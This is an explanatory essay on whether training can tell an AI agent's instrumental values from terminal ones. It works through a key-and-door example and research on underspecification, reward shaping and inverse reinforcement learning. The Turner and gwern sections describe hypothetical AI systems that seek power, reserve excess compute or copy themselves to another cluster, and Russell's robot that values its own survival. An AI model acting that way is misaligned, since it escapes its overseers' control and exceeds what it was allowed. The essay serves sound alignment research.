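# Can an Instrumental Value That Always Paid Off in Training Be Told from a Terminal Value?

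## What are instrumental, terminal and cached values?

An *instrumental value* is the value that an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, places on something only because it expects that thing to lead to something else it values. A *terminal value* is the value that an agent places on something for itself, whatever it leads to. Some writers call this an "intrinsic value" or a "final goal". Moral philosophers have used this distinction since ancient Greece. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it much later because they train agents by rewarding behavior, and an agent that gathers money or information on every training task may do so only to complete the tasks, or may have come to value money or information for itself.

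The traditional way to tell an instrumental value from a terminal one is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of helping people in need. Someone might say that helping is good because it satisfies needs, and that satisfying needs is good because it pleases people. Eventually the person runs out of reasons and says that the thing "just is" good, which means the chain has reached something intrinsic. Ethicists want to know what is good in itself, but this report is about a psychological question, which is what a particular agent values for its own sake. A rat can't say what it values, and a program's answer may not match what drives its choices, so an observer has to rely on the agent's behavior or internals.

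People can value money instrumentally or terminally. A traveller on her last day abroad, for example, might have coins that no bank at home will exchange. If she values them only instrumentally, she spends them at the airport or gives them away, because they will buy nothing once she is home. If she likes having money for itself, she is glad to keep them. John Stuart Mill thought the second attitude common. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he wrote that money starts out no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, yet people come to desire it "in and for itself".

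A third possibility is that the traveller takes her change at the last kiosk because doing so has always been worth it, without thinking about where she will be in an hour. She would then be acting on a *cached value*, a stored estimate of how well a state or action has turned out, which an agent uses without recomputing what that state or action leads to now. Mill distinguished something similar from desire when he observed that people may, out of habit, go on willing a thing they no longer desire for itself.

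### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is its situation, such as where it stands and whether it holds a key. Its *policy* determines what it does in each state. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each state or step.

The trainer uses a reward function to score the agent. The agent may also have its own reward function, which it uses to choose actions, and the two may differ. DoorKey, a common test environment, illustrates the distinction. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a target on the other side, and the standard version gives a reward only at the target. Trainers sometimes add rewards for earlier steps to speed up learning. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function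 Approximation* (2026) describes a version that gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the target. The added rewards are part of the trainer's reward function, and an agent trained on them may or may not come to value keys.

The *value function* gives the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state, as distinct from the reward it receives in that state. Most calculations of this total use *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away counts at a fraction γ of its size, a reward two steps away at γ², and so on, so that the value of a state is the expected sum

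r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the next step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

Reward corresponds roughly to ends and value to means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a reward function to express a person's terminal goals. A state that brings no reward itself can still have a high value because of the rewards that follow it, and such a state is an instrumental goal.

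An agent can choose actions by planning or by using cached values. A planner predicts where each course of action would lead, adds up the rewards along the way and takes the course with the highest total. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give the example of PlaNet, which uses one learned model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead and another to estimate the reward along that path. An agent that uses cached values looks up a stored number for each available action and takes the action with the highest number, without predicting where it would lead. An agent can also combine the two methods by planning a few steps ahead and then using a stored estimate of the value of the state it reaches.

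### The key and the door

Suppose an agent loses 1 point of reward for fetching a key and gains 10 for opening a locked door with it. If it leaves the key alone, it gets 0. Every training episode, or full run of the task, has a locked door, and the trainer gives no reward for the key itself.

Without discounting, the starting state has a value of −1 + 10 = 9 to an agent that acts well. Once the agent has the key in hand, the cost lies behind it and the value rises to 10. Yet the step that brought it there earned a reward of −1. The most valuable state in the example is therefore one that the agent can reach only at a loss, which is about as clean a case of an instrumental value as one could ask for. (With a discount factor of 0.9 the starting state would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The figures for the example leave discounting out unless they mention a factor.)

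Now take three agents that have all finished training.

The *plain planner* values only what is behind the door. It predicts that fetching the key will bring a loss of 1 and then a gain of 10, for a total of 9. It would get 0 by leaving the key, so it fetches it.

The *cached agent* acts on a stored number instead of predicting what will happen. During training it kept one number for the action "fetch the key", starting at 0, and after each attempt it moved that number part of the way towards the episode's total reward. If it moved halfway each time, the number went to 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875, and so on towards 9. When the agent now stands before a key, it fetches it because the stored number is close to 9. It doesn't consider the door, even though the door helped produce that number during training.

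The *bonus planner* looks ahead as the plain planner does, but its own reward function also includes a *terminal bonus*, b, the value it places on holding a key, apart from any use of it. Fetching the key is worth −1 + b + 10 = 9 + b. With b = 2, the total is 11, and the agent fetches the key.

All three do the same thing in every training episode and get the same reward from the trainer. The value of b could be almost anything. A planner that mildly disliked keys, with b = −5, would still give fetching the key a net value of 4, so it would fetch it. This is a case of underspecification, in which several different solutions fit the training data equally well.

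The agents behave differently when the door is open and the key has no use. The plain planner expects −1 from fetching the key and leaves it where it is. The bonus planner with b = 2 expects 2 − 1 = 1 and takes it. The cached agent also takes it, at least until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its estimate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar pair of environments built for language model agents. In KeyDoorEnv, the agent needs a key to get past a door that blocks its path, while in KeyNoDoorEnv the door is gone and the key does nothing.

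### Why the difference matters for AI

The distinction matters partly because AI systems that infer what people want can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice has two possible explanations. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. A common method of learning a reward function from people's choices assumes that they choose by reward alone. When people also consider what comes later, the method can learn a reward function that treats a means as an end.

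This can do a lot of harm in their small model with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward. From there it can pass through an instrumental state, with a reward of -1, to a terminal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for a long while. Suppose that M is 20, each stay in the common state lasts a hundred steps, and the learned reward function wrongly assigns +1 to the instrumental state. A full round then earns 21 in about a hundred steps under the learned function, or roughly 0.2 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there permanently. Its reward under the person's real reward function is -1 per step, the worst average the model allows. The result depends on the instrumental state being easy to stay in and the terminal state being hard to revisit, and the three authors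 leave a general theorem for later work.

The larger worry is what AI agents themselves come to want. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that some things, such as resources, information and staying in operation, help with a very wide range of final goals. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. Many of them are forms of power, so a capable agent might seek power whatever its final goals are. Philosophers dispute this. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and David Thorstad argues that the formal results do not support the claims based on them. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea but thinks it may predict less than its supporters hope, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals.

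That debate is about power as a means, and a means stops being useful once its goal is reached. Ngo and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot that only has to fetch a coffee has a use for its own survival until the coffee arrives. If the robot valued survival for its own sake, it would still value it after delivering the coffee. Keeping tasks small and finite might therefore restrain an agent that values survival only as a means, but do little to restrain one that values it for its own sake.

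Training could plausibly produce the second kind. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to tend to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them, much as evolution gave people a desire for social approval because approval correlated with reproductive success. They count an outcome as a goal when a policy "consistently" plans towards it, and add in a note that, read strictly, this means pursuing the outcome even when it serves no further purpose, so only terminal goals would qualify. Another note says that resources also appear on their list of instrumental goals, which is no coincidence because what helped on many training tasks will probably help afterwards for similar reasons. We would therefore expect an agent to gather resources after training whether it valued them terminally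 or instrumentally. Their position paper offers this account of how training produces such goals as a conjecture, without an experiment to support it.

### Turner's argument and gwern's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who earlier worked on theorems about when optimal policies seek power, has turned the thought into an explicit six-step argument.

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
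2. This process will reinforce, and generalize, the behaviors that get tasks done reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions repeatedly.
6. The circuits that training has strengthened will give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

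He concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. He calls the sixth step "likely" in one version of the argument but gives it only "a decent chance" in the other. The first five steps are hard to dispute if "power" includes money, access and computing time. The argument depends mainly on the sixth, because it infers what the agent now wants from what training rewarded.

In Turner's mild case, an AI reserves slightly more computing power than its experiments need, "just in case", and no single decision looks worse than an innocent mistake. In his serious case, it copies itself to another cluster with the same excuse, possibly believing that it is serving the user. Neither case involves a secret plan. Turner compares this behavior to sycophancy in chatbots, which he hypothesizes now flatter as a matter of course because training rewarded flattering answers so often.

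Turner draws two predictions from the argument. Agentic systems should be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and they should seek power outside the situations they trained on, in ways that do not seem part of any larger plan for getting power. He admits that both predictions are imprecise, but argues that vague predictions are better than none.

The pseudonymous essayist gwern answered that both already seem to be true, and that neither needs the new hypothesis. Language models are easy to steer in general, and they often apply useful rules of thumb that fit into no larger plan. A flexible agent that faces unpredictable tasks ought to keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, even when it cannot name the use, for the same reason that people buy insurance. An agent that never did so would be a bad agent for any purpose. On this view Turner has described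 ordinary instrumental drives under another name. (gwern also doubted that "intrinsic" means much once one gets down to single circuits.)

The insurance point holds in the key example. Suppose the door in front of the agent is open, but the plain planner sees a one in five chance of a locked door further on. Fetching the key subtracts 1 and adds an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2, for a net gain of 1. The bonus planner with b = 2 is certain that there are no more doors, but it also has a net gain of 1. Both pick up a key that has no visible use, so Turner's second prediction is true of both.

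His first prediction, that language models are easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, holds up a little better because it is comparative. It could be true even if models are easy to steer in general. But measuring such a difference would not decide between the two accounts either, because an agent with long practice in acquiring resources as a means would presumably also be quick to pursue them as an assigned goal.

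Turner's response survives only in another forum user's paraphrase. According to that user, Turner said gwern had taken him to mean the opposite of what he meant, which was that the agent as a whole simply wants power, and that the reinforced circuits are not seeking it because some broader plan requires it. This is a claim about what causes the behavior, and it adds no new prediction about the behavior. It also leaves unclear which of the other two agents he has in mind. A circuit that seeks power because doing so has been rewarded so often could be the beginning of a terminal bonus, or it could be a cached value that the agent has not yet had a reason to revise.

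## When can training not tell a means from an end?

In the key example, every planner with a bonus above −9 earns the same reward from the trainer. More training of the same kind would not tell these planners apart, because they would also earn the same reward on each new locked door. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from systems that have no goals, such as image classifiers, because researchers can train the same classifier dozens of times and compare the results.

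### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data similar to their training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favor the wrong solution. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around spots they thought cancerous. Any classifier trained on those photographs would tend to do the same, because the ink predicts the diagnosis there. In an underspecified problem, a good solution scores as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure favors it, so repeating the same procedure can produce different models. The example of the key and the door is underspecified in this sense.

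The same difficulty arises in a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.15 per day and 20 infectious days grows at 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1 per day, and so does one with a rate of 0.6 and 2 infectious days. But the first would have about 30% of the population infected at its peak, and the second about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started the fitting from. The locked-door episodes narrow down b even less, because they show only that 9 + b is above zero.

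To look for underspecification in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. After checking that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data, they gave them all a *stress test*, a set of inputs chosen to reveal differences between solutions. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

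An earlier experiment showed more clearly what copies of a model may disagree about. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. A model can do well on such data by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs where this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

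McCoy and colleagues think that training had many equally attractive solutions, and small accidents decided which one each copy reached. Guessing would have scored 50% on these pairs, so even the best copy had not really mastered the grammar. But the copies seem to have learned different things. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that the relatively successful copies and the failed ones lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low error separated by worse solutions.

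Differences between seeds can also be noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another sentence task. The standard deviation of the smaller model's test error between runs was 0.80 points, but would be only 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model it would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08, so nearly all of that variation came from real differences between the runs. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller model, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0% to 66%, which is far too wide a range for test-set noise. Even with only a hundred test sentences, such noise would give an accuracy score a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

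Recent work has found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of a speech recognition model differed by 0.04 points in word error rate on recordings like those in training and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed with the fewest errors on the first set had the most on the second. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes accounting for variation between seeds when calculating how large a lead one model needs to be called better than another.

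Agents, too, can get equal scores with different solutions. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison of controllers for walking robots. A simple controller that moves the legs in a fixed rhythm, without using sensors, was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. None of these experiments tested whether a system valued something as a means or an end, but they make it hard to infer from equal reward that two systems have the same values.

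### Two readings of "always pays off"

The claim that resources help in every training task can mean either that an agent does better by gathering some than by gathering none, or that gathering more is always worthwhile, however many the agent already has. Real tasks often fit the first reading but seldom the second. For example, an AI system that runs experiments always needs some computing time, but it wastes money if it reserves ten times what it needs, and the trainer can penalize that waste.

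With a single key and a locked door, training only requires b to be above −9. Now suppose the trainer adds three spare keys that open nothing, and subtracts 1 from the reward for each one fetched. A planner gains b − 1 from each spare, so one with b = 2 picks up all three, and its reward from the trainer falls from 9 to 6. (Agents trained to open chests with keys have made much the same mistake when keys were plentiful.) Training now discourages any bonus above 1, which confines b to between −9 and 1.

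This upper bound assumes that the planner values every key equally. A planner that gives itself a bonus only for its first key would leave the spares alone, however large that bonus is. To detect it, the trainer needs episodes in which even the first key is useless, such as those with an open door. The cached agent can pass both the spare-key and open-door tests without planning. If it stores separate numbers for useful and useless keys, the number for useless keys settles near −1 and the agent stops fetching them.

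The trainer can tighten the bounds further with keys that are just barely worth fetching or just barely not worth fetching. Suppose the door in front of the agent is open, and the chance of a locked door further on is p. The key is then worth 10p − 1 on average, which is zero when p is 10%. At 9% the key is worth −0.1, so a planner with a bonus above 0.1 fetches it when it should not. At 11% it is worth 0.1, so a planner with a bonus below −0.1 leaves it when it should fetch it.

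| Episodes in training | Values of b that earn full reward |
|---|---|
| A locked door and one key | above −9 |
| The same, plus useless spare keys | between −9 and 1 |
| The same, plus single keys with a 9% or 11% chance of a use | between −0.1 and 0.1 |

Training can narrow the range of b a good deal, but as the range narrows, the reward provides less evidence about the values that remain. For example, when the planner fetches a key that has a 9% chance of being used, its reward is either −1 or 9, and the mistake lowers its reward by only 0.1 on average. It would take about 800 such episodes for the average loss to be as large as its standard error.

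### When the revealing episodes are rare

The bounds also assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible reward, but real training usually stops a little short of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves results about this case. Its example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, one that mostly calls for the same behavior as the intended goal. In some mazes, the best way to pursue the proxy goal is also one of the best ways to pursue the intended goal. In others, called *distinguishing* mazes, the mouse can lose a substantial amount of reward by pursuing the proxy goal.

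For their first theorem, they scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training accepts any policy within some small tolerance of the best. If the share of training made up of distinguishing mazes is no larger than that tolerance, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal after training, at the expense of the intended one. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not how often training finds it.

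In the key example, suppose one episode in a thousand contains a useless spare key. A planner with b = 2 loses 1 point in that episode, or 0.001 points per episode on average, out of a possible 9. Hardly any training procedure would detect a loss that small. The upper bound of 1 on b is still correct for a perfect optimizer, but in practice it constrains b very little.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest changing the mix of episodes as the agent learns. An opponent looks for the levels, or versions of the task, with the largest *regret*, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best it could get there. Against the planner with b = 2, the opponent would fill training with spare keys. Their second theorem shows that if a policy is within the tolerance of the best possible result against this opponent, it is also within that tolerance on any other mix of the same levels. When a planner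 is offered a single optional key, its worst mistake loses just under |b| points, so a tolerance of 0.01 points would keep b within about ±0.01.

In experiments on small grid worlds, methods of this kind resisted proxy goals better than standard training did, though they did not always find the policy that the theory guarantees. That guarantee also depends on the trainer being able to build the distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. It is easy to build a level with useless keys, but much harder to build a believable task in which spare money or information certainly has no later use. An agent that doubts the money or information is useless has a good instrumental reason to keep it.

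### When an agent can stay at the means

An agent can also go wrong by staying at the means and never moving on to the end. Marklund and colleagues, whose three-state example showed how costly this can be, define exactly what it is to mix up the two. Let r be the true reward function and V\* the value function, measured here as the total reward above the long-run average that follows from a state under the best policy. A reward function conflates reward and value if it expresses the same preferences as

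(1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation.

Suppose that in the same example the terminal state has a reward M of 20, and an agent trying to leave the common state has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step. The best policy then averages a reward of about 0.19 per step. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a value of 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. The means is almost as valuable as the end, even though the means has a reward of −1 and the end has a reward of 20.

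Mixing in a small share of value can therefore change what the agent does. With β = 0.1, the instrumental state gets a mixed reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96. An agent that maximizes the mixture can collect that reward on every step by staying there, compared with about 0.2 per step for going round through the terminal state. A β of just over 0.06 is enough to make it stay.

The theorem generalizes this calculation. Take any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state small enough, every policy that maximizes the conflated reward has a true average of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues also show how full conflation can arise. If people compare single steps and choose by reward plus the value of where each step leads, a standard method of learning rewards from choices recovers the value function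 itself, up to a constant. They see the same kind of mistake in an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward function for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung. (Some rewards for means are harmless, since potential-based shaping leaves optimal behavior unchanged.)

In all of these results, the error is in the trainer's reward function, which a program has learned incorrectly from people. The agent does what the trainer rewards, so more training only makes it better at staying in the instrumental state. If the trainer's reward function is correct and the mixture is in the agent's own reward function, training pushes against the mixture, because an agent that stays in the instrumental state gets −1 per step from the trainer when it could get 0.19. The error is disastrous when the agent can stay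 at the means and can rarely reach the end, but these same conditions make the error easy to notice if training includes them.

A small change to the key example shows this. Suppose the planner gets a bonus of b for every step on which it holds the key and leaves the door shut, and that it discounts at 0.9 per step. Opening the door now is worth 10, and waiting one step before opening it is worth b + 0.9 × 10, so the planner waits if b is above 1. (The bound from spare keys happens to be 1 too.) The same comparison applies at every later step, so the door stays shut and the trainer sees an agent that has stopped working. With a bonus of 0.5, the planner opens the door at once, just as the plain planner does. If the door opened by itself as soon as the agent had the key, a bonus of any size would stay hidden.

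### Equal reward, different updates

When the reward leaves a range of values open, the value an agent ends up with depends on how training changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training algorithm uses a single number, the reward, to adjust many parameters, each according to how much it affected the output. Two agents can act alike while relying on different parameters, so the same reward can change them in different ways.

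Suppose an agent estimates what a key is worth, before subtracting the cost of fetching it, as

b + s × w

where the second term counts only when the agent sees a locked door. Training adjusts b and w, both of which start at 0. The fixed number s measures how strongly the sight of a locked door registers in the network. Training on locked doors raises the estimate to 10. A change in w affects the estimate s times as much as the same change in b, so w moves s times as far. At the end, b equals 10/(1 + s²).

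If s is 1, b ends at 5. If s is 4, b ends at about 0.6 and the locked door accounts for the other 9.4. Both agents estimate a key at 10 in every training episode and earn the same reward. When the door is open, the first expects 5 − 1 = 4 from fetching the key and fetches it. The second expects 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and leaves it. The reward did not choose between them, but the way the door appeared in the network did. (A number like this b could be a terminal bonus or a cached value, since both make the agent fetch the key regardless of the door.)

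Earlier training matters for the same reason. If b starts at 3, only 7 points are left to share out, and b ends at 6.5 in the first agent and 3.4 in the second. But if the agent has already learned that keys are worth 10 at locked doors, and b is still 0, there is no error to correct, so b never grows.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found effects like these in agents that learned to reach colored shapes in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object and another 96 to reach first one kind and then a second. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, drawn from 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not settled them. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice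 in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than color did. Values from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents valued its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. To explain this, Brown and Young built a model partly inspired by theories of animal conditioning. It represents an agent's values as a few hidden numbers that change step by step in whatever direction would raise the agent's training reward. The model predicted the agents' preferences from their training history, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

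So in simple cases, researchers can predict which of several equally rewarded solutions an agent will learn. It is unclear how far this extends to means and ends, because the competing features in these mazes all belonged to objects that ended the episode when the agent reached them, and no agent had to fetch one thing to get another.

Some researchers expect parameter updates to favor terminal values. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses whether an AI would pursue reward for its own sake or as part of a longer-term plan. Several motivations fit training equally well, so which one the AI develops depends on what the essay calls "implicit priors". Patterns of thought that apply in many situations may get more reinforcement, and reasoning that training never uses may be lost. In the example with the keys, the plain planner checks whether there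 is a door to open, and in every episode there is one. If training gradually removes the check, the agent will want keys whether or not there is a door.

Redwood Research gives an argument for this but no experiment. The argument also depends on what else the agent does. A planner that looks ahead in all its tasks is always using the same machinery, and checking for a door takes almost no extra computation. The bonus would then be the unused part, because planning is already enough to make the agent fetch the key. Many training procedures also apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters unless training on the task maintains them. In such an agent, it could remove the bonus and leave the planning.

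## Which terminal values can behavior reveal?

An observer who can change the task may learn more about an agent's values than the training reward shows. For example, opening the door distinguishes the plain planner from the bonus planner with b = 2. But two agents with different reward functions can behave alike in every task they could be given. The first general result on such hidden differences came from research on how to speed up training safely.

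### Rewards that cancel out

Rewarding partial progress can teach an agent to collect those rewards without ever reaching its goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 points at a goal. Suppose the trainer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forwards then gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn more by moving forwards and back forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

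The remedy is to subtract 3 points for every move away from the goal, so that a round trip earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, add the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. Whatever potentials the trainer chooses, every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

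The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along any path the agent might take. With each step discounted as usual, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After n steps, what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, the first part shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Without discounting, the sum still reduces to −Φ(s₀) if every episode ends in a state with a potential of zero.

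In the example with the key, suppose the potential is 2 while the agent holds a key, and 0 before that and after the episode ends. Without discounting, the agent gains 2 points when it picks up the key and loses them when the episode ends. If the door is open, fetching the key is worth −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, so the agent leaves the key, as the plain planner does. The bonus planner with b = 2 keeps its 2 points, so it takes the key for a net gain of 1.

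With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains 1.8 points when it picks up the key, loses 0.2 for each further step it holds the key, and loses 2 at the end. The discounted total is zero however long it keeps the key.

A potential can even change which steps appear rewarding. Suppose each state's potential equals its value to the plain planner: 9 in front of the locked door, 10 with the key in hand, and 0 after the episode. Fetching the key now brings a reward of −1 + 10 − 9 = 0, opening the door brings 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and walking away brings 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. The agent still fetches the key and opens the door, exactly as the plain planner does, because doing so is still 9 points better than walking away. But someone who read this reward function might conclude that the agent hates leaving keys behind and doesn't care what is behind the door.

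Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward function, except multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, can alter the optimal policy in some environment. That environment may be quite different from the one the agent trained in.

Without discounting, a revealing environment must exist for any added reward that is not a difference in potential, because there are two routes between the same two states that earn different amounts of it. Suppose the amounts differ by 2 points. An observer can build an environment that offers only these two routes and, apart from the added reward, gives 1 point less for the route that earns more of it. An agent takes that route only if it has the added reward. For a terminal bonus on keys, both routes lead through the open door, but one includes a detour to the key.

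Many rewards that researchers add in practice do change behavior. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that rewards for "intrinsic motivation", such as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, can often accidentally change the optimal policies. Similarly, if an agent with a terminal value for information kept the reward it got from exploring, then in some tasks it would explore more than the task warranted.

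### A repaid bonus or a high first estimate

The theorem covers agents that already behave optimally, so a bonus that is later taken back might still affect behavior while an agent is learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that different initial Q-values would explain any such effect equally well.

His proof concerns *Q-learning*, a method in which the agent keeps a cached value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After each step, the agent compares this estimate with the reward r it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, then moves the estimate part of the way towards that sum.

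Take two learners. The *shaped learner* receives the potential-based reward at each step. The *optimistic learner* receives no added reward, but all its estimates start higher by the potential of the state. The shaped learner's error after a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where "max" picks out the best action a′ in the next state. The optimistic learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s) and Φ(s′), so its error is

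r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number, so after the same experience the two learners correct their estimates by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s). The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest estimate. It also does not change the probability of each action under the usual exploration rules, which depend only on differences between estimates. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related learning methods.

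The shaped learner gets 2 points for picking up the key and loses them at the end of the episode. The optimistic learner gets no bonus, but at first it overestimates by 2 points the value of every action it can take while holding the key. Although the shaped learner has an unusual reward function and the optimistic learner only has a cached value that starts too high, they would make the same choices from the first episode to the last. Even with a complete record of their training, we could not tell which was which.

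An agent with a repaid bonus and an agent with high starting estimates can both behave noticeably differently from one with neither. Wiewiora points out that starting estimates strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. If the estimates start too low, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high, and the environment has no chance events, the growth stays polynomial, which is much slower. An observer might therefore notice that an agent tried keys unusually often early in training, but could not tell from this whether the cause was a repaid bonus or high starting estimates.

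### Finding a value by changing the price

A terminal bonus is easier to find if the agent keeps it from task to task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has the same intrinsic reward in every task and maximizes the sum of that reward and a task reward, which the observer knows. In their driving example, the task reward might be for parallel parking and the intrinsic reward for courtesy, such as not boxing in other cars. In the paper, the agent is a person and the observer is a computer, but the mathematics is the same when a person tests an artificial agent.

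They first ask which intrinsic rewards no task could tell apart. If the rewards belong to states, the answer is only those that differ by a constant. Adding the same amount to every state makes no difference because the agent is always in some state and collects that amount whatever it does. (This assumes that tasks go on forever. An agent that could end an episode early might put off doing so if the constant were positive.)

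Behavior can distinguish any two intrinsic rewards that differ by more than a constant. The observer chooses a task reward that exactly cancels one of them in every state, which makes an agent with that intrinsic reward indifferent between all policies. For an agent with the other intrinsic reward, at least two states still have different total rewards. The observer starts the agent in the worse of these two states and lets it either stay there or move permanently to the better one. An agent with the other reward will move, while the indifferent agent may stay.

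Amin and colleagues then measure the intrinsic reward by binary search. They set it to 0 in one reference state, which they can do because adding the same constant to every state's reward does not change the agent's choices. They assume that it lies between −1 and 1 in every other state. In each of these other states, the agent can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there forever.

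1. The observer sets the task reward of a state to 0. If the agent stays, the state's intrinsic reward is at least 0. If it leaves, the intrinsic reward is at most 0.
2. Suppose the agent stayed. The intrinsic reward is now known to lie between 0 and 1, so the observer sets the task reward to −0.5. The agent stays only if its intrinsic reward makes up for the loss, which means that it is at least 0.5.
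3. The observer continues in this way, each time setting the task reward to minus the midpoint of the remaining range. Every choice halves the range.

After seven tasks, the midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value. A policy includes a choice for every state, so the observer can search all the states at once. The number of tasks therefore depends on the precision required, not on the number of states.

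The same search can find b, the key's terminal value. The door is open and the agent knows it, and the observer varies the penalty for fetching the key. A planner takes the key if b is greater than the penalty. The observer initially assumes only that b is between −10 and 10, and its true value is 2.

| Cost of fetching | Net worth of the key | Choice | Remaining range for b |
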